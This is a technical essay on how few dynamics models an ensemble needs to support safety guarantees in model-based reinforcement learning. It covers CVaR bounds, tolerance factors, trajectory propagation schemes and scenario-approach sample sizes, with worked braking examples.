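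The same arithmetic applies to small sets of test episodes. Hou, Chen and Rui (*BCPPO*, 2026) evaluated each trained policy on 20 episodes and reported the CVaR of the worst 5%, which they acknowledge is the largest cost observed. Such estimates tend to understate the tail, although this matters less when comparing policies if the bias is similar for each.

Theorists have derived concentration bounds, which limit how far the plug-in CVaR is likely to be from the truth. For costs between 0 and 1, *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* proves that with probability at least 1 − η the error is at most a constant times

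√( ln(M/η) / (δ²M) ).

Because δ is squared, moving from a 5% tail to a 1% tail requires about 25 times as many members. When all costs lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1, but at δ = η = 0.05 the expression equals 19 for five members and 15 for ten. The theorem does not specify the constant, but with five members the bound would be informative only if the constant were below about 0.05.

A second family of bounds has explicit constants. It relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which concerns the share of a sample at or below each cost level. With probability at least 1 − η, this share nowhere exceeds the true share by more than

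ε = √( ln(1/η) / (2M) ).

Moving a fraction ε of the probability from the lowest predicted costs to the highest possible cost, then computing the CVaR of the resulting distribution, gives a safe upper bound on CVaR. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) both derive bounds this way, following earlier work by Thomas and Learned-Miller.

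At η = 0.05, ε is 55% for five members and 39% for ten. Both values exceed 5%, so the bound assigns the highest possible cost to the whole 5% tail, and the upper limit on CVaR equals that cost whatever the members predict. The bound becomes informative only when ε drops below 5%, which takes 600 members.

Part of this requirement comes from the method, which covers every quantile at once, although only the tail matters. A better bound could require fewer members, but ten would still be too few. Suppose that costs can range from 0 to b and every member predicts 0. A posterior in which 5% of the models predict b and the rest predict 0 would produce this result with probability 77% at M = 5 and 60% at M = 10, and its CVaR is b. Any 95% upper limit that is valid for all distributions must therefore equal b when every member predicts 0. The same is true of any ensemble of up to 58 members.

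If costs have no known maximum, the designer must assume something about the shape of the tail instead. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) assumes that extreme costs become rare at least exponentially fast, and finds that estimating CVaR takes more samples than estimating the quantile when the tolerated error is above 1. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) also covers heavy-tailed costs, for which it replaces the plug-in estimate with one that truncates extreme values. The designer can hardly tell from five predictions which kind of tail a posterior has.

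### What a normal distribution adds

The results so far assume nothing about how costs vary across models. If the designer assumes a normal distribution, every member contributes to the tail estimate, not just the one with the largest cost. If the mean μ and standard deviation σ were known, the 95% quantile would be μ + 1.645σ. An ensemble provides only the sample mean C̄ and the sample standard deviation s (with M − 1 in the denominator), and C̄ + 1.645s underestimates the quantile more than half the time.

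Two corrections are standard, and they guarantee different things. The prediction factor makes the limit hold for one further draw from the posterior, such as the true dynamics. The gap between a new draw and C̄ has variance σ²(1 + 1/M), because C̄ has an error of its own. Dividing the gap by s instead of σ turns the normal distribution into Student's t with M − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier is therefore

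t(0.95, M − 1) · √(1 + 1/M),

where t(0.95, M − 1) is the 95th percentile of that distribution. It equals 2.34 for five members and 1.92 for ten.

Proschan (1952), in *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, warned that experimenters who treat the sample mean and spread as the true values "may be seriously deluding themselves". He also showed that a limit has a 95% chance of covering one future draw exactly when it covers 95% of the population on average over repeated samples. The prediction factor fixes only this average, so some samples give a limit that covers 99% of the population and others give one that covers 80%.

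The tolerance factor is for a designer who wants this particular ensemble's limit to be high enough. It chooses k so that C̄ + ks is at or above the true 95% quantile in 95% of ensembles, which statisticians call a 95/95 limit. Rearranging that condition gives

k√M ≥ (Z + 1.645√M) / (s/σ),

where Z is a standard normal variable that represents the error in the mean. The right-hand side follows a noncentral t distribution, a version of Student's t whose numerator is not centred on zero. The factor k is its 95th percentile divided by √M.

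Young (2017), in *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package*, gives this formula and a factor of 2.911 for ten observations. *Tolerance Factor (K)*, an official table from the state of Illinois, gives 4.202 for five. Young also notes that a Bayesian analysis with a standard non-informative prior gives the same one-sided limits.

The table compares the three multipliers when costs are normally distributed. The third column gives the share of plausible models whose cost exceeds the limit, averaged over many ensembles. The last column gives the share of ensembles whose limit reaches the true 95% quantile. In each cell, the first figure is for M = 5 and the second for M = 10.

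| Limit | Multiplier of s | Average share of models above the limit | Ensembles whose limit reaches the true quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.645 / 1.645 | 10.4% / 7.6% | 43% / 46% |
| Prediction | 2.34 / 1.92 | 5% / 5% | 71% / 65% |
| Tolerance (95/95) | 4.20 / 2.91 | 0.9% / 1.1% | 95% / 95% |

The plug-in limit allows about twice the intended risk at M = 5. The tolerance factor is too conservative on average, because a margin wide enough for unlucky ensembles is far too wide for typical ones. With five members, 95% confidence requires a margin about two and a half times the plug-in margin, so a designer who insists on it will reject many safe plans.

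By this standard, Wang and colleagues' margin of three standard deviations would be just large enough for a one-sided 95/95 limit with ten independent members. With the five they train, it would reach the true quantile in about 85% of ensembles.

A normal fit also removes most of the bias in CVaR. When the true value is 2.06, the normal plug-in estimate, C̄ + 2.06s, averages 1.94 with five members and 2.01 with ten, while the largest member averages 1.16 and 1.54. The improvement comes entirely from assuming a normal distribution, which is almost impossible to test with so few members.

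Blatman and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong distribution shape. They drew 5,000 samples of ten values each from a skewed distribution (a log-normal with mean 238 and standard deviation 70) and estimated the risk of exceeding a threshold, which was actually 5%. The normal plug-in method understated the risk in 68% of the samples, and the tolerance-factor method did so in 17%. With 30 values per sample, these shares rose to 71% and 25%. More data shrinks the safety margin but doesn't correct the assumed shape, so a wrong assumption can understate the risk more often in a larger sample.

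A guarantee that doesn't assume a normal distribution needs a much wider margin. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance, limits the fraction of outcomes c or more standard deviations above the mean to at most 1/(1 + c²). Guaranteeing a risk of at most 5% this way requires c = 4.36, even when the mean and standard deviation are known exactly. In the same test with ten values, an estimate based on this inequality understated the risk in only 2% of samples, but such an estimate can also greatly overstate the risk. For a normal distribution with known mean and standard deviation, it gives 27% when the true risk is 5%.

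If every member misses the slippery road, s is zero for late braking, so no multiplier helps. This happens in 77% of five-member ensembles and 60% of ten-member ones.

### How well the spread itself is known

Many safe reinforcement learning methods use the ensemble's spread directly as a penalty or safety margin. If the predictions are normal, (M − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives an exact interval for the true standard deviation σ in terms of the sample standard deviation s. With 95% confidence, σ lies between 0.60s and 2.87s at M = 5, and between 0.69s and 1.83s at M = 10.

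The interval extends much further upwards, the dangerous direction, than downwards. Five draws from a wide distribution can easily fall close together by chance, but they are less likely to be far more scattered than the distribution itself.

BCPPO, the algorithm of Hou and colleagues, is a recent method that depends on such a spread. It trains five networks to predict future cost, called critics, and penalizes actions on which they disagree. Critics aren't dynamics models, but the statistics of a five-member sample are the same. The paper includes a theorem on how accurately M critics measure the variance of their predictions, under the idealized assumption that these are independent and lie between −Q and Q. The error in the variance is then at most

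√(2VL/M) + 10Q²L/(3M), with L = ln(4/η),

with probability at least 1 − η. Here V is the variance of the squared deviations from the mean. The proof uses one inequality to control the average squared deviation and another to control the error in the sample mean, then adds the two.

At η = 0.05, L is 4.38, so the second term alone is 2.92Q² for five members and 1.46Q² for ten. The estimated and true variances of a quantity confined between −Q and Q both lie between 0 and Q², so they can never differ by more than Q², and the theorem gives no information at either ensemble size. Even without the first term, the bound needs 15 members to fall below Q² and 147 to fall below a tenth of Q².

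This failure is due more to the bound than to the spread, because the theorem must hold for all bounded distributions, including the worst cases. The chi-squared interval instead assumes normality and gives a wide but usable range. Hou and colleagues do not base a safety claim on the theorem, and they state that the penalty is neither a tail probability nor a guaranteed error bound.

### Tasks that need only a few members

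An average is much easier to estimate than a tail. The standard error of C̄ is σ/√M, or 0.45σ for five members and 0.32σ for ten. This is often precise enough to choose between plans whose average costs differ clearly, which is what PETS uses its ensemble for. But the models' estimates of the risk of late braking vary so widely that even their average is imprecise. The true average is 4.5%, and the standard error is 8.8 percentage points with five members and 6.2 with ten.

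Small ensembles can also detect plans that are unsafe in a large share of plausible models. If a plan is unsafe in half of them, there is a 97% chance that it is unsafe in at least one of five ensemble members. If it is unsafe in 30% of them, the chance is 83% with five members and 97% with ten. A worst-member rule can thus screen out such plans, even though it cannot enforce a 5% limit.

Ranking states by uncertainty is easier than measuring the uncertainty. Suppose the true standard deviation is twice as large at one state as at another, and the predictions are normal and independent between the two. An ensemble of five then ranks the states correctly about 90% of the time, and an ensemble of ten about 97%. With a threefold difference, an ensemble of five ranks them correctly 97% of the time. An agent can use this ranking to decide where to collect more data or where to slow down.

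Hou and colleagues tested this use of disagreement on real critics. For 15 fixed policies, they removed a region of states from the training data, such as the fifth with the largest observation values, and trained new five-member ensembles on the rest. They then measured the probability that the critics disagreed more on a random state from the removed region than on a random state from elsewhere, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.753, compared with 0.585 in a control trained on equally many examples drawn from all regions. For a region defined by a random combination of state and action features, it was 0.670, compared with 0.571 in the control.

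However, the critics' disagreement did not predict the size of their errors. Across more than 223,000 transitions, its rank correlation with prediction error was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. It also identified the worst tenth of the errors barely better than chance, with a score of 0.52 on the same kind of scale. One reason is that all five critics learn from the same target values, so an error in those targets shifts their predictions together and leaves the disagreement unchanged.

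## Can more simulated trajectories make up for few models?

Running a trained network takes far less compute than training another one, so a designer with five dynamics models can simulate a plan thousands of times under each. The extra simulations reduce the error from chance within each model, but not the error from having sampled only five models.

### Two terms in the variance

Let pₘ be the probability that the plan violates the safety condition under member m, and let p̂ be the share of all M × K simulated trajectories that do so. For a given set of members, p̂ is on average equal to the mean of the pₘ, and its variance is the average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) over the members, divided by MK. A different ensemble would have had a different mean, and for independent members the variance of that mean is Var(pₘ)/M. Adding the two gives

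Var(p̂) = Var(pₘ)/M + E[pₘ(1 − pₘ)]/(MK).

Raising K shrinks the simulation term, on the right, towards zero. The model term, Var(pₘ)/M, does not contain K.

Both plans have a true averaged risk of 4.5%. For late braking, pₘ is 0.9 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, so Var(pₘ) is 0.0385 and E[pₘ(1 − pₘ)] is 0.0045. For the lane change, pₘ is always 0.045, so the model term is zero. The table gives the standard deviation of p̂ for a five-member ensemble, in percentage points.

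| Trajectories per member (K) | Late braking | Lane change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | 0.1 |

With many trajectories, the estimated chance of a violation from late braking is 0 in the 77% of ensembles with no slippery-road model, 18% in the 20% with exactly one, and at least 36% in the rest. A planner that counts pooled violations, like that of Thananjeyan and colleagues, and allows 5% accepts the plan in 77% of ensembles and rejects it in 23%, and simulating more trajectories changes neither figure.

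Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people in only a few villages. For late braking, five models with unlimited simulation give an estimate as precise as one from 5.6 trajectories that each come from a different model. With 100 trajectories, the standard deviation is 8.8 points under five models and would be 2.1 points under 100 models.

Many plans lie between these extremes. If the risk is 2% in half of the plausible models and 7% in the other half, raising K from 4 to 1,000 cuts the estimate's standard deviation from 4.7 points to 1.2. The two variance terms are equal at K = E[pₘ(1 − pₘ)]/Var(pₘ), which is 68 for this plan and 0.12 for late braking. For a plan like this, the four trajectories per member that PETS uses are far too few.

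Researchers who simulate factories or queues use a similar decomposition when they estimate the simulation's inputs from limited data. Xie, Nelson and Barton (2020), in *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation*, use it to decide whether more simulation alone could substantially reduce the overall uncertainty. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation* (2019) shows that the simulation part vanishes with more runs, but the input part does so only with more real-world data. Similarly, real data about the road would reduce Var(pₘ), whereas more ensemble members would only average over that variation more accurately.

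However, a small ensemble is a poor basis for this diagnosis. If none of the five models includes the slippery road, every simulated trajectory is safe. The estimates of both terms are then zero, and the designer sees no sign that anything is missing.

Too few trajectories per member cause a different error when a rule is applied to each member separately. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) describes the general pattern, in which too few models make the result variable and too few runs per model make it biased. Suppose a designer wants to know what fraction of models put the lane change above a 5% risk. The true risk is 4.5%, so the correct answer is none. But with K = 4, a single collision puts a member's estimate at 25%, and 17% of members have at least one. Adding members makes the estimated fraction more precise but leaves it centered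 on 17%. At K = 100 the fraction rises to 30% because the true risk is so close to the limit. Bringing it below 1% takes about 10,000 trajectories per member.

### Keeping one member or redrawing it

The decomposition assumes that each trajectory uses one member from start to finish. Chua and colleagues describe two schemes for PETS, TS∞ and TS1, and only TS∞ meets this assumption. Both start with 20 copies of the current state, called particles. In TS∞, the planner assigns each particle a member and draws the particle's next state from that member's Gaussian at every step of the plan. In TS1, the planner picks a new member at random for each particle before every step.

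TS∞ matches the usual assumption that the true dynamics are unknown but do not change during an episode. It also keeps epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separable, so a planner can treat them differently. The planner in *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023), for example, is optimistic about epistemic uncertainty, which the agent can reduce by exploring, and pessimistic about aleatoric uncertainty.

TS1 is nonetheless common. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) reports that most recent model-based methods redraw the model parameters at each step. The barrier-function planner of Kaypak and colleagues does the same. Chua and colleagues found that the choice of propagation technique made only a minor difference to reward, but it can change a tail probability substantially.

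Suppose a car brakes over ten time steps. Four of the five ensemble members predict good grip. The fifth predicts a slippery road, on which the car travels one metre too far at every step. The car collides if the total excess is more than five metres.

With TS∞, one trajectory in five uses the slippery-road member throughout, overshoots by ten metres and collides, so the estimated risk is 20%. With TS1, each step has a one-in-five chance of being slippery, and a collision requires at least six slippery steps out of ten, which has a probability of 0.6%. The average overshoot is two metres under both schemes, but the plan fails a 5% chance constraint under TS∞ and meets it under TS1. Simulating more trajectories under TS1 would only make the 0.6% estimate more precise.

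Redrawing amounts to simulating a road whose surface changes at random at every step, which none of the five members predicts. This thins the tail when harm builds up over many steps, but fattens it when one bad step is enough. If the car left the road at the first slippery step, TS∞ would still put the probability of leaving the road at 20%, but TS1 would put it at 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, studied the case where errors build up. In one of their examples the state follows

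next x = 0.95x + θ + w,

where w is fresh noise with variance 1 at every step and θ is an unknown constant. They simulated 20,000 trajectories and found that redrawing θ at each step gave a much narrower spread than keeping it fixed. If θ also has variance 1 and x starts at zero, the standard deviation after 20 steps is 13.2 with a fixed θ and 4.2 with a redrawn one. The probability that x exceeds 10 is 22% in the first case and 0.9% in the second.

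Hewing and colleagues warn that this error could cause failures in safety-critical applications. For Gaussian processes, they propose making each step of a trajectory consistent with the earlier ones, or drawing one whole function per trajectory, which is the counterpart of TS∞. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, identify the same mistaken assumption of independence in earlier work and extend the analysis to continuous-time models.

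*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht et al., 2026) seems to find the opposite. It shows that TS1 trajectories from an ensemble trained on a random walk spread out much more than the real random walk. The two results are compatible because they compare the spread with different things. In the example above, a real system with one true value of θ has a standard deviation of only 3.0 after 20 steps, since only w varies from run to run. Redrawing θ gives 4.2, which overstates the variation in the real system but greatly understates the designer's uncertainty about it.

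Their alternative, Infoprop, is designed to reproduce the real system's randomness. At each step it merges the members' Gaussian predictions into one, giving more weight to members that predict less noise. It ends the trajectory when the members disagree too much at one step or when too much uncertainty has built up over several steps. This assumes that the merged prediction has negligible bias when the members agree closely enough. In the braking example, with equal predicted noise, the merged model overshoots by 0.2 metres per step and two metres in total, so the car stops in time. Only the stopping rule could reveal the danger, but its threshold is not a probability of violation.

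*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* builds on Infoprop and trains a safety filter, which replaces a risky action with the nearest acceptable one. It counts excessive disagreement among the models as a kind of failure, and penalizes the filter whenever a simulated trajectory reaches either kind. The filter can therefore respond to a single model that disagrees with the rest without estimating how probable that model is. δ appears in the definition of a safe state but not in the reward that trains the filter. On two simulated tasks, the method reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods.

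### The tail within one model

More trajectories help with the aleatoric tail, the rare bad outcomes that occur by chance under a single model. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, analyse how many trajectories this takes. They train policies in one environment at a time, without an ensemble, so their N trajectories correspond to the K trajectories of one ensemble member.

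In this analysis, the relative variance of an estimate (its variance divided by the square of the true value) is roughly proportional to one over the effective sample size, which is the number of trajectories that inform the estimate. If the designer counts violations, only trajectories that violate the limit inform it, and there are about pN of these among N simulated trajectories when the violation probability is p. For a CVaR constraint, only the roughly δN trajectories with costs beyond the quantile inform it.

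At δ = 0.05, a member with four trajectories has on average 0.2 trajectories in the tail. Getting an average of 100 in the tail takes 2,000 trajectories per member, or 10,000 at δ = 0.01. Five members could simulate that many, but a robot that has to run every episode in the real world often could not complete enough episodes.

Tangri and Calliess point out an exception for costs with a fixed maximum. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average excess over the quantile is δ/2, so the CVaR becomes easier to estimate as δ gets stricter. But the gradient, which determines how to change the policy to lower the CVaR, still depends on about δN trajectories.

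Their own algorithm, Canary, replaces the tail estimate with Cantelli's inequality, the distribution-free bound from the previous section. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the episode cost and d is the budget, the constraint is

μ + σ√(1/δ − 1) ≤ d.

This rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation σ to the mean μ. The multiplier is determined by δ and rises to 7 at δ = 2%. Every trajectory with a nonzero cost helps to estimate μ and σ, so the effective sample size is fN, where f is the share of such trajectories. When almost every episode incurs some cost, as with energy use, f is close to 1 and the estimate doesn't get worse as δ shrinks.

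The advantage disappears when costs are rare. If a collision costs 1 and everything else costs 0, as in the late-braking and lane-change examples, f is the collision probability. The analysis also assumes that a few extreme episodes do not dominate the mean and variance. If an episode costs 1 in 99% of cases and 100 in the rest, every episode has a nonzero cost, so the effective sample size of 20 trajectories is 20. But there is an 82% chance that all 20 cost exactly 1, in which case the estimated σ is zero.

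Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with δ = 0.02 on three simulated tasks: a four-legged robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), navigation around hazards (PointGoal) and a walk across a partly icy grid (IcyLake). The table compares it with CVaR-CPO, which constrains CVaR directly. Canary's figures are listed first, and all figures cover the second half of training in 30 runs.

| Task | Violation probability | Runs within the 2% limit | Average reward |
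|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2% / 3.8% | 100% / 0% | 81 / 123 |
| PointGoal | 1.1% / 1.5% | 87% / 87% | 4.0 / 6.4 |
| IcyLake | 1.6% / 2.0% | 87% / 53% | 0.67 / 0.93 |

Canary violated the limit less often on every task but earned about 30% to 40% less reward. Part of its safety comes from Cantelli's inequality being conservative, not from better estimates. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended slightly outside the Cantelli constraint, yet most kept violations below 2%.

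Applying the Cantelli constraint to an ensemble's pooled trajectories would not remove the model term, because the pooled mean and standard deviation still come from the same few models.

### A tail with an assumed shape

Even within one model, extra trajectories only improve the estimate of the tail that the model assumes. Each PETS network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state. Chua and colleagues consider this reasonable if the true distribution has a single peak.

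Suppose a gust of wind pushes a car sideways by one metre in 1% of time steps, and there is no other disturbance. The push then has a mean of 0.01 metres and a standard deviation of about 0.1 metres. A network that predicts a Gaussian distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation would put the probability of a push beyond half a metre at about 4 in 10 million, instead of 1 in 100. A million simulated trajectories would accurately reproduce the wrong probability, and all five ensemble members would share the error because they all assume a Gaussian distribution.

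The simulated episode cost need not be Gaussian over many steps, since the dynamics can distort and combine the noise at each step. Methods that fit a Gaussian directly to the episode cost make the stronger assumption that it is Gaussian. Tangri and Calliess checked this assumption on their trained policies and found that the Gaussian fit understated the violation probability by a factor of about 30,000 on PointGoal and 2 million on EcoAnt.

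Chua and colleagues also found that the predicted variance occasionally fell to zero or became extremely large in unfamiliar states, so they limited it to the range seen on the training data. This prevents absurd predictions, but the width of the tail in an unfamiliar state then partly reflects the noise in familiar states.

A designer could replace the Gaussian with another distribution, such as a mixture with a separate peak for gusts. The network would still have to learn the gusts from real data, and 1,000 recorded time steps would contain only about ten of them.

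## How many models would a formal guarantee need?

With δ = η = 0.05, 59 safe predictions are enough to approve a plan that the designer fixed before drawing the models, but not one that a planner chose because those same models predicted it would be safe. A planner that searches widely tends to find plans that look safe only because the ensemble lacks the models that would predict them to be unsafe.

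Suppose a planner has 500 candidate plans, each unsafe in 6% of plausible models, just over a 5% limit. Each has a 2.6% chance of passing the worst-member rule with 59 members, so a designer who tests a single plan will rarely be misled. But on average 13 of the 500 pass, and the planner picks from those. Smaller ensembles let through much worse plans. If each of the 500 is unsafe in 30% of models, about 84 pass with five members and 14 with ten. Risky plans often earn more reward, for example because braking late saves time, so the planner tends to favour them.

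If the designer lists the 500 plans before drawing the models, the correction is simple. The probability that at least one unsafe plan passes is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most 500 × (1 − δ)^M. Requiring this to be at most η gives

M ≥ ln(η/500) / ln(1 − δ),

or 180 models at δ = η = 0.05. The number grows slowly with the length of the list, since ten times as many plans add only 45 models. With five members, a plan that passes could still be unsafe in up to 84% of plausible models, and with ten members in up to 60%. For a plan fixed in advance, the figures were 45% and 26%.

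This correction requires a list that does not depend on the models. The cross-entropy method in PETS violates this requirement because each round of proposals starts from the plans that scored best under the ensemble.

### The scenario approach

Planners usually adjust continuous quantities such as a steering angle, so they have infinitely many candidate plans. Control engineers developed the scenario approach for this situation. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) replaces an infinite family of constraints with a random sample, and *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) applies the idea to controllers. The designer draws M versions of the uncertain quantity, called scenarios, and finds the best solution that satisfies the constraint under all of them. If the scenarios are dynamics models, this means searching for the best plan that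 passes the worst-member rule.

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, found how far such a solution can be trusted. Let d now stand for the number of decision variables, not the cost budget. For convex problems, the probability that the chosen plan is unsafe in more than a fraction δ of all models is at most

the sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of [M! / (i! (M − i)!)] · δⁱ · (1 − δ)^(M − i).

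This is the probability of fewer than d successes in M independent trials that each succeed with probability δ. With d = 1, only the term (1 − δ)^M remains, and the guarantee again needs 59 models.

A plan with 15 steps and two controls, such as steering and acceleration, has d = 30. Five or ten trials can never produce 30 successes, so the sum equals 1 and the bound says nothing at M = 5 or M = 10. Bringing it down to 5% at δ = 0.05 takes 786 models. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, give a simpler formula that is always sufficient:

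M ≥ (2/δ) · (ln(1/η) + d).

It gives about 1,320 models for the same 15-step plan. Doubling the plan to 30 steps raises this to about 2,520. Higher confidence requires relatively few extra models, because η appears only inside a logarithm. Lowering η from 5% to one in ten billion raises the number for the 15-step plan from 1,320 to about 2,120.

Such numbers are practical when a scenario is just a set of parameter values. In one example, Campi and colleagues design a filter that cancels noise in a system with four uncertain coefficients. The design problem has three decision variables, and the team uses 5,206 scenarios to limit the violation probability to 1% with η at one in ten billion. A standard solver handles the resulting problem easily. If each scenario were a member of a deep ensemble, the designer would have to train 5,206 networks.

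### What convexity contributes

A problem is convex in the required sense if, under each model, any blend of two safe plans is also safe. In a convex problem with d dimensions, at most d models determine the solution. Campi and Garatti call the constraint from each of these models a support constraint, meaning that removing it would change the solution. The solution typically lies at a corner where several constraints meet, and d constraints are enough to fix a corner.

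Campi and Garatti illustrate this with 1,650 random points on a plane and the narrowest strip that contains them all, measured vertically. Three points determine the strip, and the other 1,647 act almost like a fresh test of it. With a probability of about 0.99999, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution the points came from.

Their proof makes this precise for problems in which exactly d models always determine the solution. Let α be the fraction of all models that violate a plan computed from d models alone. Now draw m models in total. A particular group of d determines the plan only if that plan is also safe under the other m − d, which has probability (1 − α)^(m − d) for a given α. Exactly one group does so, and all groups are equally likely, so

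[m! / (d! (m − d)!)] · E[(1 − α)^(m − d)] = 1 for every m ≥ d.

Only one distribution of α satisfies all these equations, namely P(α ≤ a) = aᵈ, and the binomial sum follows from it.

In this worst case, the chosen plan is unsafe in a fraction d/(M + 1) of models on average. With d = 30 and M = 59, that fraction is one half. The planner satisfies all 59 constraints by fitting its 30 variables to 30 of them.

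Many problems need fewer samples. Grammatico (2016) points out that the bound based on the number of variables can be stricter than necessary, and derives smaller sample sizes for constraints with certain structures. The standard bound is still used for convex control problems, for example in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), where a scenario can be a sampled sequence of disturbances over the planning horizon.

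Trajectories simulated from the same model share its errors, so a designer with five models cannot count 1,320 simulated trajectories as 1,320 independent scenarios.

Even with enough models, the guarantee covers only one planning problem. At the next time step, the agent plans from a state that depends on its previous choice, and therefore on the models used to make that choice, so applying the theorem again requires new models. For a neural ensemble, this means more training.

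### Planning through a neural network

Obstacles alone can make a problem non-convex. For example, it may be safe to pass a parked car on either the left or the right, but the average of the two plans hits the car. Neural network dynamics generally make the problem non-convex as well.

*A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) shows that the convex argument can fail even when every constraint is convex and only the objective is not. In its counterexample, the number of scenarios that can determine the solution has no fixed bound. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) adds that the optimum is often too hard to compute, and that different sets of scenarios can determine the same solution, which breaks an assumption of the standard theory.

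An older approach uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension v. In this setting, v is the largest number of models for which every possible split into "safe" and "unsafe" matches some plan. Grammatico and colleagues quote the sufficient size

M ≥ (4/δ) · (v ln(12/δ) + ln(2/η)).

If v were 30, this result would require about 13,450 models at δ = η = 0.05. It covers every plan that passes, whereas the convex bound covers only the exact optimum, which a random search such as the cross-entropy method rarely finds. But v is hard to calculate for most families of plans and can be infinite.

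The counting argument for 500 plans also works without convexity. If each of the 30 controls is restricted to ten settings, there are 10³⁰ possible plans, and the same formula requires 1,406 models. The guarantee holds however the planner searches this grid, because the count includes every plan it could propose. Storing each control as a 32-bit number gives a much finer grid and raises the requirement to about 13,000 models. Non-convexity therefore does not rule out a guarantee, but both requirements far exceed the size of current ensembles.

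A newer theory computes the bound after the planner has found its solution. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, restate its main theorem. The complexity k of a solution is the smallest number of scenarios that would produce the same solution on their own. With probability at least 1 − η, the violation probability is at most 1 − t, where t solves

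(η/M) × the sum over m from k to M − 1 of [m! / (k! (m − k)!)] · t^(m − k) = [M! / (k! (M − k)!)] · t^(M − k).

If k = M, the bound is 1. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for convex problems, uses the same notion of complexity to bound the risk of the solutions it computes.

When a single model determines the plan (k = 1), the formula at η = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 76% with five models and 50% with ten. Lowering the limit to 5% requires 134 models, far fewer than 1,320. The designer cannot rely on this smaller number in advance, however, because k can be as large as M in a general non-convex problem, as Gallo and colleagues note.

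Finding k may also require removing models one at a time and planning again after each removal. This is practical with ten members, but the theorem concerns the optimal plan. When a random search returns a different plan after a removal, the designer can't easily tell whether the removal or chance caused the change.

Gallo and colleagues calculate the required sample size in advance for one class of non-convex problems, in which uncertainty only shifts a limit up or down. Only the tightest version of each limit then matters, so the complexity cannot exceed the number of limits. Ensembles of neural dynamics models fall outside this class because their members differ in how they predict actions will change the state.

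### From most models to the true system

All these bounds describe the plan's safety in a new model drawn from the same distribution as the ensemble. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) applies the scenario approach to policies across sampled environments and offers the same kind of guarantee. Such a guarantee applies to the real system only if that system is itself a plausible draw from the distribution.

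Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, give conditions under which a plan that is safe in most scenarios is approximately safe in all of them. They assume that similar scenarios give similar constraint values, and that every ball of radius r in the space of scenarios has some minimum probability. Such a plan can then violate its limit only slightly, even in the worst scenario, because a large violation would extend to a whole ball of neighbouring scenarios.

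Such a ball may contain very little probability. With five unknown parameters, the probability is of the order of r⁵, or 1 in 100,000 at r = 0.1. Using that figure as δ raises the number of models sufficient for the 30-variable plan from 1,320 to about 6.6 million. The unknown in a dynamics model is a whole function, which has no fixed number of parameters.

### Drawing a model close to the truth

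Another way to get a guarantee for the true system is to draw enough functions that at least one is close to the true dynamics everywhere. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) proves how many draws this takes when the functions come from a Gaussian process. The paper treats the true dynamics as fixed rather than drawn from the process, and assumes a known limit B on their size and roughness.

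The proof starts from the small-ball probability, the chance that a function drawn from the prior stays within a distance r of zero everywhere. This probability is usually written e^(−φ(r)), where φ(r) grows as r shrinks. Data concentrate the process around its posterior mean, so a posterior draw stays within r of that mean with at least that probability.

The true function generally differs from the posterior mean. Moving the centre of the ball from the mean to the true function reduces the probability by at most a factor of e^C, where the designer can compute C from B and the data. Each draw therefore lies within r of the truth with probability at least

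p = e^(−(C + φ(r))).

All M draws miss with probability at most (1 − p)^M. If the measurement noise has a known maximum, it is enough to take

M ≥ ln η / ln(1 − p).

For other common kinds of noise, η/2 replaces η, because the calculation of C can then fail too.

This is the formula for a fixed plan with p in place of δ. Five draws suffice at 95% confidence only if each has at least a 45% chance of being close to the truth everywhere. For ten draws, the chance must be at least 26%. Chances this high may be realistic when the data already determine the dynamics almost completely, but p shrinks quickly as the tolerance tightens. For the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice for very smooth functions, the number of draws that suffices grows faster than any fixed power of 1/r. For rougher functions, it can grow exponentially in a power of 1/r.

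Having several unknown components makes the problem harder, because one draw must be close in all of them at once. If a draw has a 10% chance of being close in each component, its chance of being close in all seven components of a system is 1 in 10 million, and that system needs about 30 million draws.

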